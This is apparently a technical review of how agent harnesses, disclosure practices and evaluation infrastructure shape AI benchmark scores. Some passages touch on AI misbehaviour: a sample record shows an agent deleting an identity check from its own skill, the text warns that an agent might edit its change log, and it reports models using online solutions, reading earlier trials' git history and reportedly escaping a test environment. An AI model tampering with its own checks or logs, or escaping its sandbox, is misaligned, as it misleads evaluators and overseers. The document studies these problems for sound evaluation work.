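Yunbei Zhang and colleagues ran 3 × 3 × 100 × 2 = 1,800 trials, which cost $215.79 and would have taken 84 hours if run one after another. Harness-Bench required 20,454 trials, including some with images and other media. Its average API cost of about $0.25 per trial implies a total of roughly $4,000 for the models with published prices. Yao and colleagues ran only one trial per combination and task, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary on a second run.

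Hard tasks cost far more to run. In the experiments by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 cost $20.28 per Terminal-Bench 4 task in the PI harness. At that price, running this one pair of model and harness on the 63 tasks cost about $1,280, six times as much as Yunbei Zhang and colleagues' entire experiment. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on HAL with only one or two harnesses per benchmark, and they left one model out of a web benchmark because they expected it to cost another $20,000.

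The spread of scores also depends on which harnesses the evaluator picks. That choice is arbitrary because, as Yunbei Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, there is no standard way to measure how different two harnesses are. They crossed three models that had nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (44.6 to 45.4) with three harnesses ranging from minimal to full. This design suited their question about closely matched models, but it made harnesses more likely to appear to matter more than models.

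Summary measures can also depend on which harnesses are tested. Shao Zhang and colleagues rate a harness by its score as a percentage of the best score that any tested harness achieved with the same model. They count only trials that ended normally with a result the grader could use, and average the percentages over benchmarks. On a single benchmark, a harness that scores 45% when the best scores 50% gets a rating of 90. If the evaluator adds a harness that scores 60%, the first harness's rating falls to 75, although its score is unchanged.

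Evaluators may have to build part of what they test. In the study by Li, Zhou and colleagues, Kimi K3 got its best score on all three benchmarks with the open-source openJiuwen. But openJiuwen is a framework for building agents, so the researchers had to assemble a coding agent from its parts. On two benchmarks, they also had it tell the model before every call how much time was left. Another team's openJiuwen agent might do better or worse.

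These choices matter most for general claims about whether models or harnesses have more influence. A buyer can avoid much of the problem by testing only the models and harnesses on a shortlist, which also makes it more affordable to test every combination.

### Disclosing the harness

Whichever comparison evaluators prefer, readers need to know which harness produced a score. According to *CORE-Bench is solved*, most published model evaluations don't disclose it. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues propose that every benchmark submission include a Harness Card, which covers their seven disclosure layers without requiring any particular design. A shortened card for a hypothetical refund agent could look like this:

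| Layer | Entry |
|---|---|
| Execution | Isolated container with a copy of the shop's database; no internet access; at most 40 steps |
| Tool | verify_identity, get_order, list_payments, refund, close_ticket; timeouts count as retryable errors |
| Context | At most 32,000 tokens; a model summarises older steps; no memory between tickets |
| Scheduling | One tool call at a time; up to three attempts after a retryable error; stops when the ticket is closed |
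| Observability | Logs every model response, tool call and automatic retry |
| Verification | Checks the format of each tool call; does not check for repeated payments |
| Governance | Refunds up to $100 without human approval |

A careful reader could predict the double refund from the Tool, Scheduling and Verification entries.

The card describes one configuration, but a harness can change between trials or even during one. The portable specification that Gertler and colleagues published in October 2026 therefore adds records of each run. It divides the harness slightly differently, into eight components, and keeps sandboxing separate from permissions because either can fail alone. For example, the refund agent's container could work perfectly while the agent issued a refund it had no authority to make.

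For the same agent, some of the specification's fields might read:

```
release       refund-desk 1.4, 3 November 2026
models        Model A chooses actions; Model B summarises old steps
may change    the text of the refund skill
may not       the $100 limit
run start     release 1.4, with this shop's returns policy loaded
change        step 12: the agent deletes the identity check from the skill;
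              permitted; in force until the end of the run
run end       ticket closed; edited skill saved
```

Without the line for step 12, an investigator would see that the release's refund skill included an identity check and that the agent skipped it in the trial, and might blame the model for ignoring its instructions. The specification requires a record of every "material" change, meaning a change to any of the eight components, to the model, or to the ability to save and reverse changes. It doesn't require a record of every tool call. Each record includes who or what requested the change, whether it was authorised, how long it lasted and whether anyone reversed it.

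An agent that can edit its own harness might also be able to edit this record. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend storing the record where the agent cannot write, allowing only additions, and checking it against independent observations of the configuration. This would take new engineering work. According to their example entry for Claude Code, users can partly reconstruct changes from logs, but the product doesn't produce the three run-level records by itself.

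Developers may also resist publishing details they regard as trade secrets. The specification lets them keep source code and prompts private if they retain the originals for authorised auditors. Gertler and colleagues expect the most effective pressure to come from leaderboards that require disclosure for entry and institutions that require it before purchase. The Harness Card is separate from HarnessCard, an earlier template proposed by other researchers that describes a harness once, at publication.

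Disclosure can't replace a controlled comparison. If two agents' cards differ in six fields, a reader can see what might explain the gap in their scores but not how much each difference contributed. Neither proposal has a required field for whether the developer tuned the harness on the benchmark's tasks or trained the model inside that harness, though both matter for native comparisons. The portable specification allows extra fields for particular domains, so a leaderboard could add these two.

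## How much of a score comes from the harness

When several models have each been run in several harnesses, an evaluator can calculate how much of the variation in scores is associated with the model and how much with the harness. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues use this calculation to support their Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, changing the harness often affects scores at least as much as switching between frontier models of similar ability. In their own experiment, the harness accounted for much more of the variation than the model did. Other experiments of this kind found that the two accounted for similar amounts or that the model accounted for much more, mainly because they used different models, harnesses and tasks.

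### Splitting a grid of scores

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The agents solved these percentages:

| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.17 |
| Harness's mean | 53.17 | 58.00 | 63.17 | 58.11 |

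Each score is the sum of four parts:

```
score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction

model effect   = model's mean − overall mean
harness effect = harness's mean − overall mean
interaction    = whatever is left over
```

For GPT-5.4 in the minimal harness, the sum is 58.11 + 0.89 − 4.94 + 0.94 = 55.00. The model is slightly better than average (+0.89), and the harness is much worse (−4.94). The final +0.94 means that GPT-5.4 scores a little higher in the minimal harness than expected from the model's and harness's averages.

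The variance of each part is the average of its squared values, in squared percentage points:

```
model        (0.06² + 0.89² + 0.94²) / 3  =   0.56
harness      (4.94² + 0.11² + 5.06²) / 3  =  16.67
interaction  (same method, nine cells)    =   1.81
```

The harness accounts for 88% of the total, the interaction for 9% and the model for 3%.

Yunbei Zhang and colleagues report a different figure, a ratio of 7.80. They divide the average variance across harnesses for each model (18.48) by the average variance across models for each harness (2.37). Both averages include the interaction variance of 1.81, since 16.67 + 1.81 = 18.48 and 0.56 + 1.81 = 2.37. Wang and colleagues prove that such averages include the interaction in any complete grid. The ratio therefore shows correctly whether the harness or the model has the larger effect, but a large interaction pulls it towards 1. Without the interaction,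 the ratio here would be about 30. That figure is no more useful, because chance could have produced the small model variance it divides by.

### Why the harness dominates this grid

The ten-point rise from the minimal to the full harness is real, since the two runs of each combination differed by at most one point and all three models improved at both steps. A much larger budget doesn't explain the rise either, because the trials cost $78 in total with the full harness and $71 with the minimal one.

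The harness's share of the variance depends on how far apart the chosen harnesses and models score. The researchers chose three nearly equal models but harnesses that ranged from minimal to full. The harnesses' mean scores are about five points apart. Three models spaced five points apart would have produced the same variance.

The selection of models affects this comparison more than the selection of harnesses does. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers the harness variance from 16.7 to 6.7, still far above the model variance of 0.3. But adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the other three in every harness would raise the model variance to about 75 and leave the harness variance at 16.7. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues therefore limit their thesis to comparable models, and they don't present the 7.80 as universal. They also concede that "comparable" has no independent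 definition yet, because they matched the models using leaderboard scores, which also depend on harnesses.

The cited leaderboard evidence has a similar limit. The six leading models on SWE-bench Pro scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points by moving from that harness to Claude Code. Models at the top of a leaderboard usually have similar scores, so comparing only those models will tend to overstate the harness's effect relative to the model's.

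The ranking reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because half of them depend on a difference of one trial. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues count six reversals out of a possible nine, from three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses. Each combination of model and harness had 200 trials, so one trial is worth half a point. Two of the reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's lead of 59.0 to 58.5 over GPT-5.4 in the improved harness, and a third depends on GLM-5.1's lead of 52.5 to 52.0 over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal one. The other three depend on gaps of 2 to 5 points.

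The step limit, which was 50 for every agent, also contributed. In the logs, agents in the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke other tests. With a higher limit, some of those trials might have succeeded, which would have narrowed the difference in scores between the harnesses.

### Eight strong models in seven harnesses

Harness-Bench, by Yao and colleagues, tests ten models in each of seven existing products, and its scores give partial credit. The products were not built as a ladder, and the models were not chosen to be close in strength. Two of the models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, are much weaker than the rest. The table splits the mean scores on the 274 general tasks in the same way as before, first for the eight stronger models and then with one entry removed or the weaker models added.

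| Included | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight strongest models, seven harnesses | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| The same without the harness Nanobot | 2.1 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The same without the model GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| All ten models, seven harnesses | 27.3 | 5.9 | 19.9 |

Among the eight strongest models, the choice of model and the choice of harness affect scores about equally, but each effect comes largely from one outlier. Nanobot averages 64.4, while the other six harnesses average between 67.3 and 68.7. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 70.7, while the other seven models average between 65.8 and 67.7. Choosing among those six harnesses would probably change the average score by about one point, and choosing among those seven models would probably change it by about two.

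The largest value in the first row is in the last column, but much of it could be chance, because Yao and colleagues ran each task only once per combination. Suppose repeating a trial typically changed its score by 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1. Chance would then give each combination's mean a variance of 0.25² / 274, or 2.3 squared points. In a grid of this size, three quarters of that variance would fall in the last column, accounting for 1.7 of the 2.6 there. A few pairings are too far from their expected scores for chance to explain. Kimi-K3 in Claude Code, for example, scores 5.9 points less than the two averages predict.

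Adding the two weaker models raises all three figures, the model's most of all. The interaction grows mainly because of Qwen3.8-27B, which scores 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Yao and colleagues found one cause of the gap in the trajectories. Goose has no dedicated tool for reading text files, so models must read them through the command line. Other models did so, but Qwen kept calling a nonexistent tool named read or read_file. These calls occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks whose trajectories the researchers inspected, so they can't explain the whole gap. In other trials, Qwen reached the right decisions in Goose but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote a plan or the required files.

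A failure like this is better described as a mismatch between the model and the harness, since GPT-5.6 Terra gets its best score in Goose and Qwen works in OpenCode.

### The same agents on different tasks

The kind of task can change the result as much as the choice of models. In Shao Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same four models ran in the same four harnesses on several benchmarks, with four trials per task. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the harnesses were DeepAgents, OpenCode, Pi CLI and Codex CLI. Splitting their published scores for each benchmark gives these shares of the variance, rounded to whole percentages:

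| Benchmark | Model | Harness | Interaction and chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench: 400 tasks with multi-turn services | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2: command-line work | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| SWE-bench-45: 45 coding issues | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| LOCA-Bench: 75 planning tasks with long contexts | 9% | 67% | 23% |

The harness's share ranges from 3% to 67%, and the selection of models and harnesses can't explain that range because the agents are the same in every row. On VitaBench, the four harnesses average between 39.6% and 42.5%. On LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI averages 57.0% and the other three between 15.4% and 25.2%. MiniMax M3 completed 87.0% of LOCA-Bench trials in Codex CLI and 12.7% in Pi CLI. A plausible reason is that LOCA-Bench tests how an agent handles more material than fits comfortably in its context, which depends largely on the harness. Shao Zhang and colleagues didn't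 test this explanation by switching individual mechanisms on and off.

Wang and colleagues' medical experiment accounts for chance most clearly. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, with three runs of each combination. The repeated runs let them separate the interaction between model and harness from run-to-run variation, which is impossible with one run per combination. Averaged over four kinds of task, 58% of the variance came from the model and 18% from differences between repeated runs, while the harness and its interaction with the model contributed 12% each.

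These averages also hide differences between tasks. On questions about long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25%, or 40% including the interaction. On clinical data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation accounted for 40% and the model for 36%. The choice of models mattered here too. The model outweighed the harness on every kind of task when all five models were included. Limiting the comparison to the three models featured in the paper's main results put the harness ahead on patient histories and raised the ratio that Yunbei Zhang and colleagues use from 0.64 to 1.45.

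### Finishing the work

A harness can change a score without changing the quality of the work, simply by affecting whether the agent finishes and submits it. Shao Zhang and colleagues measure this with the valid completion rate:

valid completion rate = trials that end normally and leave something the grader can use / all trials

A trial can complete validly even if the work is wrong, so the completion rate helps show whether a low score comes from invalid trials or poor work. MiniMax M3 in Codex CLI scored 36.4 on AgentSkillOS, a benchmark in which agents choose skills and deliver files. Just over a third of its trials completed validly, but those trials averaged about 95, so a developer should look first at how this agent stops and submits its work. Kimi K2.7 in Codex CLI had the opposite problem on ClawMark, a set of office workflows that last several simulated days. Every trial completed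 validly, but the average score was 12.0. In OpenCode, the same model had a lower completion rate (88%) but scored 70.4.

Shao Zhang and colleagues checked whether Kimi had announced actions in its reasoning without carrying them out. It had done so in 40.5% of its ClawMark trials in Pi CLI, 6.8% in Codex CLI and none in the other two harnesses. Pi CLI and Codex CLI also had low scores, but most of the 58-point gap must have another cause, because within each of these two harnesses the affected trials scored less than 1.3 points below the unaffected ones.

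Shao Zhang and colleagues rate a harness by its "fit", which is its score as a percentage of the best score achieved with the same model. They count only validly completed trials. The geometric mean of a harness's fit across models is its cross-model fit, which penalises a harness that works badly with one model.

| Harness | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K2.7 | Qwen3.6 | Cross-model fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
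| OpenCode | 86.9 | 87.1 | 88.6 | 87.5 |
| Pi CLI | 73.7 | 76.2 | 81.7 | 77.1 |
| Codex CLI | 72.4 | 60.5 | 91.2 | 73.6 |
| DeepAgents | 60.6 | 61.3 | 71.3 | 64.2 |

OpenCode stays first whichever model or benchmark is left out. Second place is less certain, because the difference between Pi CLI and Codex CLI is 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 7.1, and the two swap places when Kimi is left out. A team that uses only Qwen3.6 would do slightly better with Codex CLI than with OpenCode.

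Wang and colleagues found the same kind of effect on medical calculations and questions about patient histories. For the same model, the share of trials with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. On questions that every harness answered, scores differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 in eight of ten cases. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the harness ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation trials. A longer limit might have narrowed the gap without any change to the harness.

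An agent can exit normally without producing the files its task requires. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran small models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses on tasks that required output files. In 127 of 357 usable trials, the agent left none of the required files, and 85 of those trials still ended with a normal exit signal. The share of trials with none of the required files ranged from 6% in Mingbird, the researchers' own harness for small models, to 69% in mini-SWE-agent.

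Mingbird checks for finished work before it lets an agent stop, and Wang and Huang expected this to explain its lead. But switching off all six checks made no clear difference to the average score at any model size. With the smallest model, removing a different rule, which blocks repeated tool calls, lowered the score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without tests like these, a developer could easily credit the wrong mechanism.

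### Gaps from zero to 28 points

Many studies report the largest score gap that changing the harness produced for one model. These gaps vary even more than the shares, partly because "harness" can cover the tools, the budget and technical faults as well as the loop.

Starace found that Claude Opus 4.7 answered 84% of GAIA's Level 2 questions in a harness with a planner, an actor and a rater, and 56% in ReAct. The 28-point gap is among the most widely cited in this literature, but two features of the experiment make it hard to interpret:

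- **Tools.** The ReAct agent had a web browser. The agents in the other two harnesses had web search instead, and also a text editor. Those two harnesses share the same tools, and Opus 4.7 did almost equally well in both. The contrast that produces most of the gap is therefore the one in which the tools changed along with the loop.
- **Errors.** A fault in how Anthropic's software library handled certain web errors ended many trials, mostly in the two structured harnesses. The 28 points exclude those trials. If they count as failures, the gap is 14 points.

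Excluding the errors is reasonable because the fault wasn't part of either harness's design. But each harness is then scored on a different mix of questions, so the true gap could lie between the two figures. The comparison is cleaner for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the easier Level 1 questions. It answered 23% of them in the harness that plans first and then executes, clearly fewer than in the planner-actor-rater harness with the same tools.

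*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tests seven harnesses with each of three models on coding issues. The largest gap between harnesses running the same model is 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. The harness nanobot was 10.3 points behind the best harness with that model but only 2.1 points behind with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The study also includes a version of the GenericAgent harness that an automatic optimiser had improved using the test tasks. The paper acknowledges that this version's gains don't belong in a fair comparison.

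Even larger gaps appear when one of the harnesses was not designed for the task. Yunbei Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which GPT-5 solved 46% of a small set of coding issues in SWE-Agent, a coding harness, and 12% in a general-purpose one. This result is useful to anyone considering the general-purpose harness for coding, but it is little help in choosing between two good coding harnesses.

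Experiments that compare competent harnesses tend to find smaller differences. In February 2026, METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses. It estimated the length of task, measured in human working time, that each agent could complete with a 50% success rate, and repeated the comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of the resamples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%, which slightly favors Triframe. These results don't prove that the harnesses are equal, and METR tested only one pairing per model. Its preliminary results also suggested that Opus 4.5 works better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger of METR's two harnesses for that model.

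*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Eight points is four tasks, and every smaller difference was compatible with zero. But the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Typical failures, such as idle loops and timeouts in OpenCode, appeared with both models, which suggests that they came from the harness.

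Two agents can therefore have similar pass rates only because the token limit is high. If one needs 40 times as many tokens as the other, they may look equal under a high limit and very different under a low one. METR checked for this by raising its limit for Claude Code, but most comparisons use only one limit. Spending more also does not always improve results. In Harness-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol cost almost three times as much in Nanobot as in OpenClaw but earned full credit on fewer tasks, 24.8% compared with 31.0%.

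### Do stronger models depend less on the harness?

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harness adds less to a more capable model, which might plan, recover from errors and check its own work without help. It used five Qwen and five DeepSeek models to compare mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line, with the more elaborate OpenCode. It also compared published SWE-bench Verified scores for the same model in different harnesses. The table shows some of its results beside Starace's.

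| Comparison | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands over mini-SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 13.6 points | Claude 4 Sonnet: 5.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent | Qwen3-Max: 6.0 | Qwen3.7-Max: 2.7 |
| GAIA Level 1, best over worst of three | Claude Haiku 4.5: 25 | Claude Opus 4.7: 3 |
| GAIA Level 2, best over worst of three | Claude Haiku 4.5: 26 | Claude Opus 4.7: 28 |

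The first three rows match the expectation, as do figures that Guo and colleagues collected for SWE-bench Verified. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to the developer's harness raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 10.9 points and the newer Gemini 3 Pro's by 2.0. A high starting score leaves less room for improvement, but that doesn't explain the whole decline in gains. Switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands eliminated 29% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures but only 16% of Claude 4 Sonnet's.

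The controlled result for Qwen is less certain. On the 300 tasks Hu and colleagues used, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 18 tasks to 8, and chance may have contributed a good deal to a change that small. The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode barely helped the oldest, helped the middle ones more, and gave the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an advantage of two tasks (34.3% to 33.7%).

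On more open-ended work, Hu and colleagues found the reverse. In ProgramBench, where the agent rebuilds a program from its behaviour, only the newest models benefited consistently from OpenCode. On the full benchmark, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. On GitTaskBench, which asks agents to accomplish practical goals with existing code repositories, the elaborate harness likewise helped each model family only after its models reached a certain strength. Starace's Level 2 results are consistent with this. They contradicted Starace's prediction, publicly registered before the experiment, that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness.

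Some of this disagreement can arise from the scale alone. Suppose a better harness doubles the odds of success for every model:

| Success rate in the basic harness | In the better harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points |

If a harness improves every model's odds of success by the same factor, a researcher whose models score between 10% and 50% would report that stronger models gain more, while one whose models score between 50% and 90% would report the opposite. Wang and Huang found a similar problem in their data. A harness that no small model could operate made the gap seem to grow with model size, and tasks that the best agents had already mastered made it seem to shrink. When they included a model from another family, the gap peaked in the middle. They concluded that their four model sizes couldn't settle how the gap changes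 with model size.

The scale doesn't explain why OpenCode added almost nothing to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on the SWE-bench Pro sample, because the model solved only about a third of the tasks and had plenty of room to improve. Hu and colleagues suggest that repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually affects only a few files. Developers may also have trained recent models heavily on such tasks. A model that has learned the routine doesn't need a harness to supply it, but may still need help organising its work when it builds a whole program.

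Harness-Bench seems to offer broader support for the expected trend. Across its ten models, Yao and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's mean score and how much its score varied between harnesses. However, failing badly in one harness both lowers a model's mean and increases its variation, so the two quantities aren't independent. Ranking the models by their best score instead weakens the correlation to about −0.5, and among the eight strongest models it nearly disappears. The best score has the opposite bias, since a model with more variable scores tends to have a higher maximum, so the true correlation probably lies between those given by the two rankings. Harness choice also affected how often strong models finished everything. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest mean, but its rate of full credit varied by 9.1 points between harnesses.

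Recent strong models appear to need little more than a basic harness to repair ordinary coding issues. But on harder or less familiar work, the stronger models sometimes gained the most from the harness, so the evidence doesn't support the general claim that harnesses matter less as models improve.

The effect of each harness component also depends on the task. Hu and colleagues added five kinds of component to mini-SWE-agent and tested them on ProgramBench. Specialised helper agents, for work such as comparing two programs' behaviour, raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 5.9 points, and dedicated file tools raised it by 4.6. Compressing the history lowered it by 4.9, probably because the agent lost detailed requirements that it needed later. But in Wang and colleagues' browser tasks, most trials without summaries failed because the history exceeded the context limit. Whether compression helps therefore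 depends on whether the history would otherwise exceed that limit, which the evaluator sets.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would include one group of closely matched models and another whose abilities differ widely, and report the variance split for each. It would use several kinds of task, including long documents, customer service, issue repair and open-ended building. Pilot runs could exclude tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails. Every harness would have the same tools and network access, and every trial would run under both a low and a high spending limit. Each combination would need at least three runs to distinguish the interaction between model and harness from chance.

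To test whether stronger models depend less on the harness, the researchers would measure model strength on separate tasks and report gains in odds as well as percentage points. If the gain in odds fell on every kind of task as models improved, stronger models would indeed depend less on the harness. If it fell only for issue repair, the models' familiarity with that work would be the more likely explanation. The researchers could then use a modular harness whose parts switch on and off, like the ones Wang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues built, to find which mechanisms were responsible.

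The design requires 57,600 trials because it combines eight models, six harnesses, four kinds of task with 50 tasks each, and two spending limits, and runs each combination three times. At Harness-Bench's average of about $0.25 per trial, that would cost about $14,400, and far more if the tasks were as hard as those in the newest coding benchmarks.

Even this experiment would mainly measure the effect of the six harnesses in it. If they were a random sample from a much larger, normally distributed population of harnesses, the variance in that population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the measured value. With 20 harnesses, the range would be 0.6 to 2.1 times. Running more tasks wouldn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from having so few harnesses.

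## The infrastructure that runs agent evaluations

When people compare models and harnesses, they assume that the machines running the trials worked as intended. A database that starts late or a file that never reaches the grader can change a score even though the agent is the same.

### The life of a trial

Harbor's *Overview* shows a trial as a short sequence: an environment starts, the agent acts in it, a grader produces a reward, and the reward joins the totals. In practice there are more steps, and each can corrupt the score. For the refund task, they could look like this:

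1. The evaluation harness loads the task package, which contains the instruction, the shop's starting data, the tests and a settings file. The risk is using the wrong version. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, anyone who requests a dataset without a version tag gets the latest one, in which the author may have reworded an instruction or corrected a test.
2. It builds the container. Sometimes the agent harness cannot run there. The developers of *AgentCompass* had to add system libraries to some SWE-bench Pro containers and give the harness OpenHands its own isolated set of packages. If a harness can't start, the score can make the model look incapable.
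3. The database, payment server and simulated customer start. If the agent begins before the database is ready, its first calls fail. Network rules can also be wrong in either direction. Harbor warns that the default internet restrictions at one cloud provider prevent many benchmarks from running correctly. With open access, NIST found three instances of GPT-5 using online solutions to the cybersecurity tasks in Cybench.
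4. The evaluation harness connects the model to the agent harness. A setting can get lost on the way. The library that Kapoor and colleagues used to reach different providers did not support GPT-5's reasoning at first. Harbor rejects unknown or invalid agent options before it starts an environment, which exposes some of these faults early.
5. The agent works under limits on steps, time and memory. Other trials on the same machine may use up the memory. Anthropic points out that trials which fail because of the same shortage are not independent, so ten such failures may be little more informative than one.
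6. The evaluation harness saves the trajectory and the files. The log may not match what the model saw. By default, the main log from Harbor's Terminus 2 reads as one continuous conversation, even if the harness replaced the model's history with a summary halfway through. A reader might blame the agent for ignoring a timeout that the summary left out.
7. The grader runs. If its script downloads packages at this point, a network failure can fail a correct solution.
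8. The evaluation harness deletes the environment. Anything it misses becomes part of the next trial's starting state. If the $80 refund is still in the database, the next agent may rightly refuse to pay again and fail. Leftovers can also help, as when Claude read the Git history of earlier trials.
9. It adds up the results. Some trials may have no score. If 60 of 100 trials pass and 10 have no score, the pass rate is 60% if the missing scores count as zero, which is Harbor's default, and 67% if the evaluator drops them.

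### Separating benchmark, harness, environment and model

Many benchmarks come with a script that loads the tasks, runs one particular agent and grades it. To test a different agent, someone has to rewrite the script and may change the grading by accident. *AgentCompass* avoids this by describing each run in five separate parts:

```
benchmark     the tasks and how to grade them
harness       the loop that turns the model into an agent
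environment   where commands run: this computer, a container or a cluster
model         its address, access key and settings
execution     how many trials run at once, and similar choices
```

The parts exchange data in fixed formats. The benchmark gives the harness a prepared task, which includes the prompt, tools and files. The harness returns a final answer and a trajectory. Benchmarks and harnesses don't depend on each other's code, so 20 benchmarks and 8 harnesses need 28 components instead of up to 160 scripts. Simple harnesses run inside *AgentCompass* itself. Products such as Claude Code run as separate programs inside the environment, which must then also keep their actions from affecting anything outside it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised the Hugging Face platform.

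The separation is not perfect in practice. On the PinchBench benchmark, Kimi-K2.6 needed a newer version of the OpenClaw harness than the other models because the older one mishandled responses that contained reasoning but no message. On τ³-bench, *AgentCompass* had each model play the customer as well as the agent. Changing the model therefore also changed the customer, and a model could lose points by playing the customer badly.

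Even well-built infrastructure may not reproduce published scores. In *AgentCompass*, GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points above its official SWE-bench Pro result when run in OpenHands, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points below its official result on DeepSearchQA, a web research benchmark. When the developer and the benchmark's leaderboard had both published a score, *AgentCompass* compared its result with the closer one, so some gaps would have been larger against the other. The paper suggests that the gaps may come from differences in harness versions and benchmark-specific changes to the harness. The gaps alone don't show which score is the better estimate.

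### Three places to run a grader

In *AgentCompass*, each benchmark specifies where its grader runs.

| Mode | Where the grader runs | Suitable task | Unsuitable task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | In the evaluation program's memory | A GAIA question with a short answer | Starting a web server, because the grader cannot contact it |
| Reuse | In the workspace the agent has just used | Starting a web server | Repairing code, if the agent could have altered the test tools |
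| Fresh | In a clean environment that receives selected files | Repairing code, with the patch applied to an untouched copy | Starting a web server, because the process does not survive the transfer |

The refund task falls between the last two. The grader needs the shop's database but should not rely on programs in the agent's container. If the database runs in a separate container, Harbor stops the agent's container before copying the evidence to a fresh grading environment, so leftover agent processes can't alter the evidence.

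According to Harbor's documentation, a fresh environment also lets the task author install the test packages in advance and give the grader different hardware or no internet access. The documentation now recommends separate grading and describes it as the future default. One drawback is that the author has to list every file the grader needs. If Harbor fails to copy a file, it continues the trial and only records the failure in a manifest, so an evaluator should check the manifest before concluding that the agent never wrote the file.

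Separate grading also lets evaluators correct a grader without running new trials. Harbor's "regrade" command runs the new tests on the saved files and reports how the scores changed. Regrading could correct the scores from a faulty grader, such as the CORE-Bench grader that rejected 96.12, but it can't make up for an ambiguous instruction, because the agent might have acted differently if the instruction had been clearer.

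### Inspect, Harbor and HAL

Frameworks for agent evaluation overlap, but they standardise different things.

| System | What it standardises | What can still differ between two users |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The toolkit for writing and running evaluations, including model connections, tools, scorers and logs | The agent harness and the tools it offers |
| Harbor | The task package, the stages of a trial and the log format | The agent harness, the cloud provider and the hardware |
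| HAL's system | The way to call an agent, the tracking of costs and the route to a public leaderboard | Whatever happens inside the agent harness |

Inspect suits researchers who want to build their own harnesses. Starace used it to write two harnesses for the GAIA experiment and took the third, ReAct, from Inspect's companion library. ReAct kept that library's tools, which made the comparison uneven despite the shared toolkit. Starace also had to patch Inspect so that Gemini could use its own web search alongside the other tools.

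Harbor is more useful to people who want to share tasks. A Harbor task doesn't depend on Harbor's own software, and Inspect can run it through a bridge that Meridian Labs documents. But converting an existing benchmark to the format can change its difficulty, so Harbor asks contributors for a parity experiment, in which the same agents attempt the original and the converted tasks. The example in the documentation uses 100 of 500 tasks, averages three trials and costs $150. A test of that size would catch a badly broken conversion but could easily miss a difference of two or three points.

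HAL is designed to compare many agents on a fixed set of benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before HAL, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. HAL can run an agent through the same interface on a laptop, in a container or on hundreds of rented machines. But it couldn't prevent one τ-bench harness from leaking test data, and the team had to discard all its results from that harness after an analysis of the logs revealed the leak.

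### Pinning versions

To repeat a run, an evaluator needs the exact version of everything that could affect the agent or the grade. For the refund agent, the record might be:

```
task        refund-timeout 1.2, with a digest of its files
image       digest of the finished container image
harness     refund-desk 1.4
model       dated snapshot, high reasoning effort
skill       refund instructions, with the commit they came from
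limits      40 steps, 10 minutes, 2 processors, 4 GB of memory
judge       dated snapshot and the wording of its prompt
execution   32 trials at once
```

A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if even one character changes. A label such as "latest" stays the same when the files behind it change. Harbor records a digest for each task and each skill. The container image needs its own digest because the task package may contain only the instructions for building it. If those instructions install the newest version of a software package, a task with the same digest can produce different containers in March and October.

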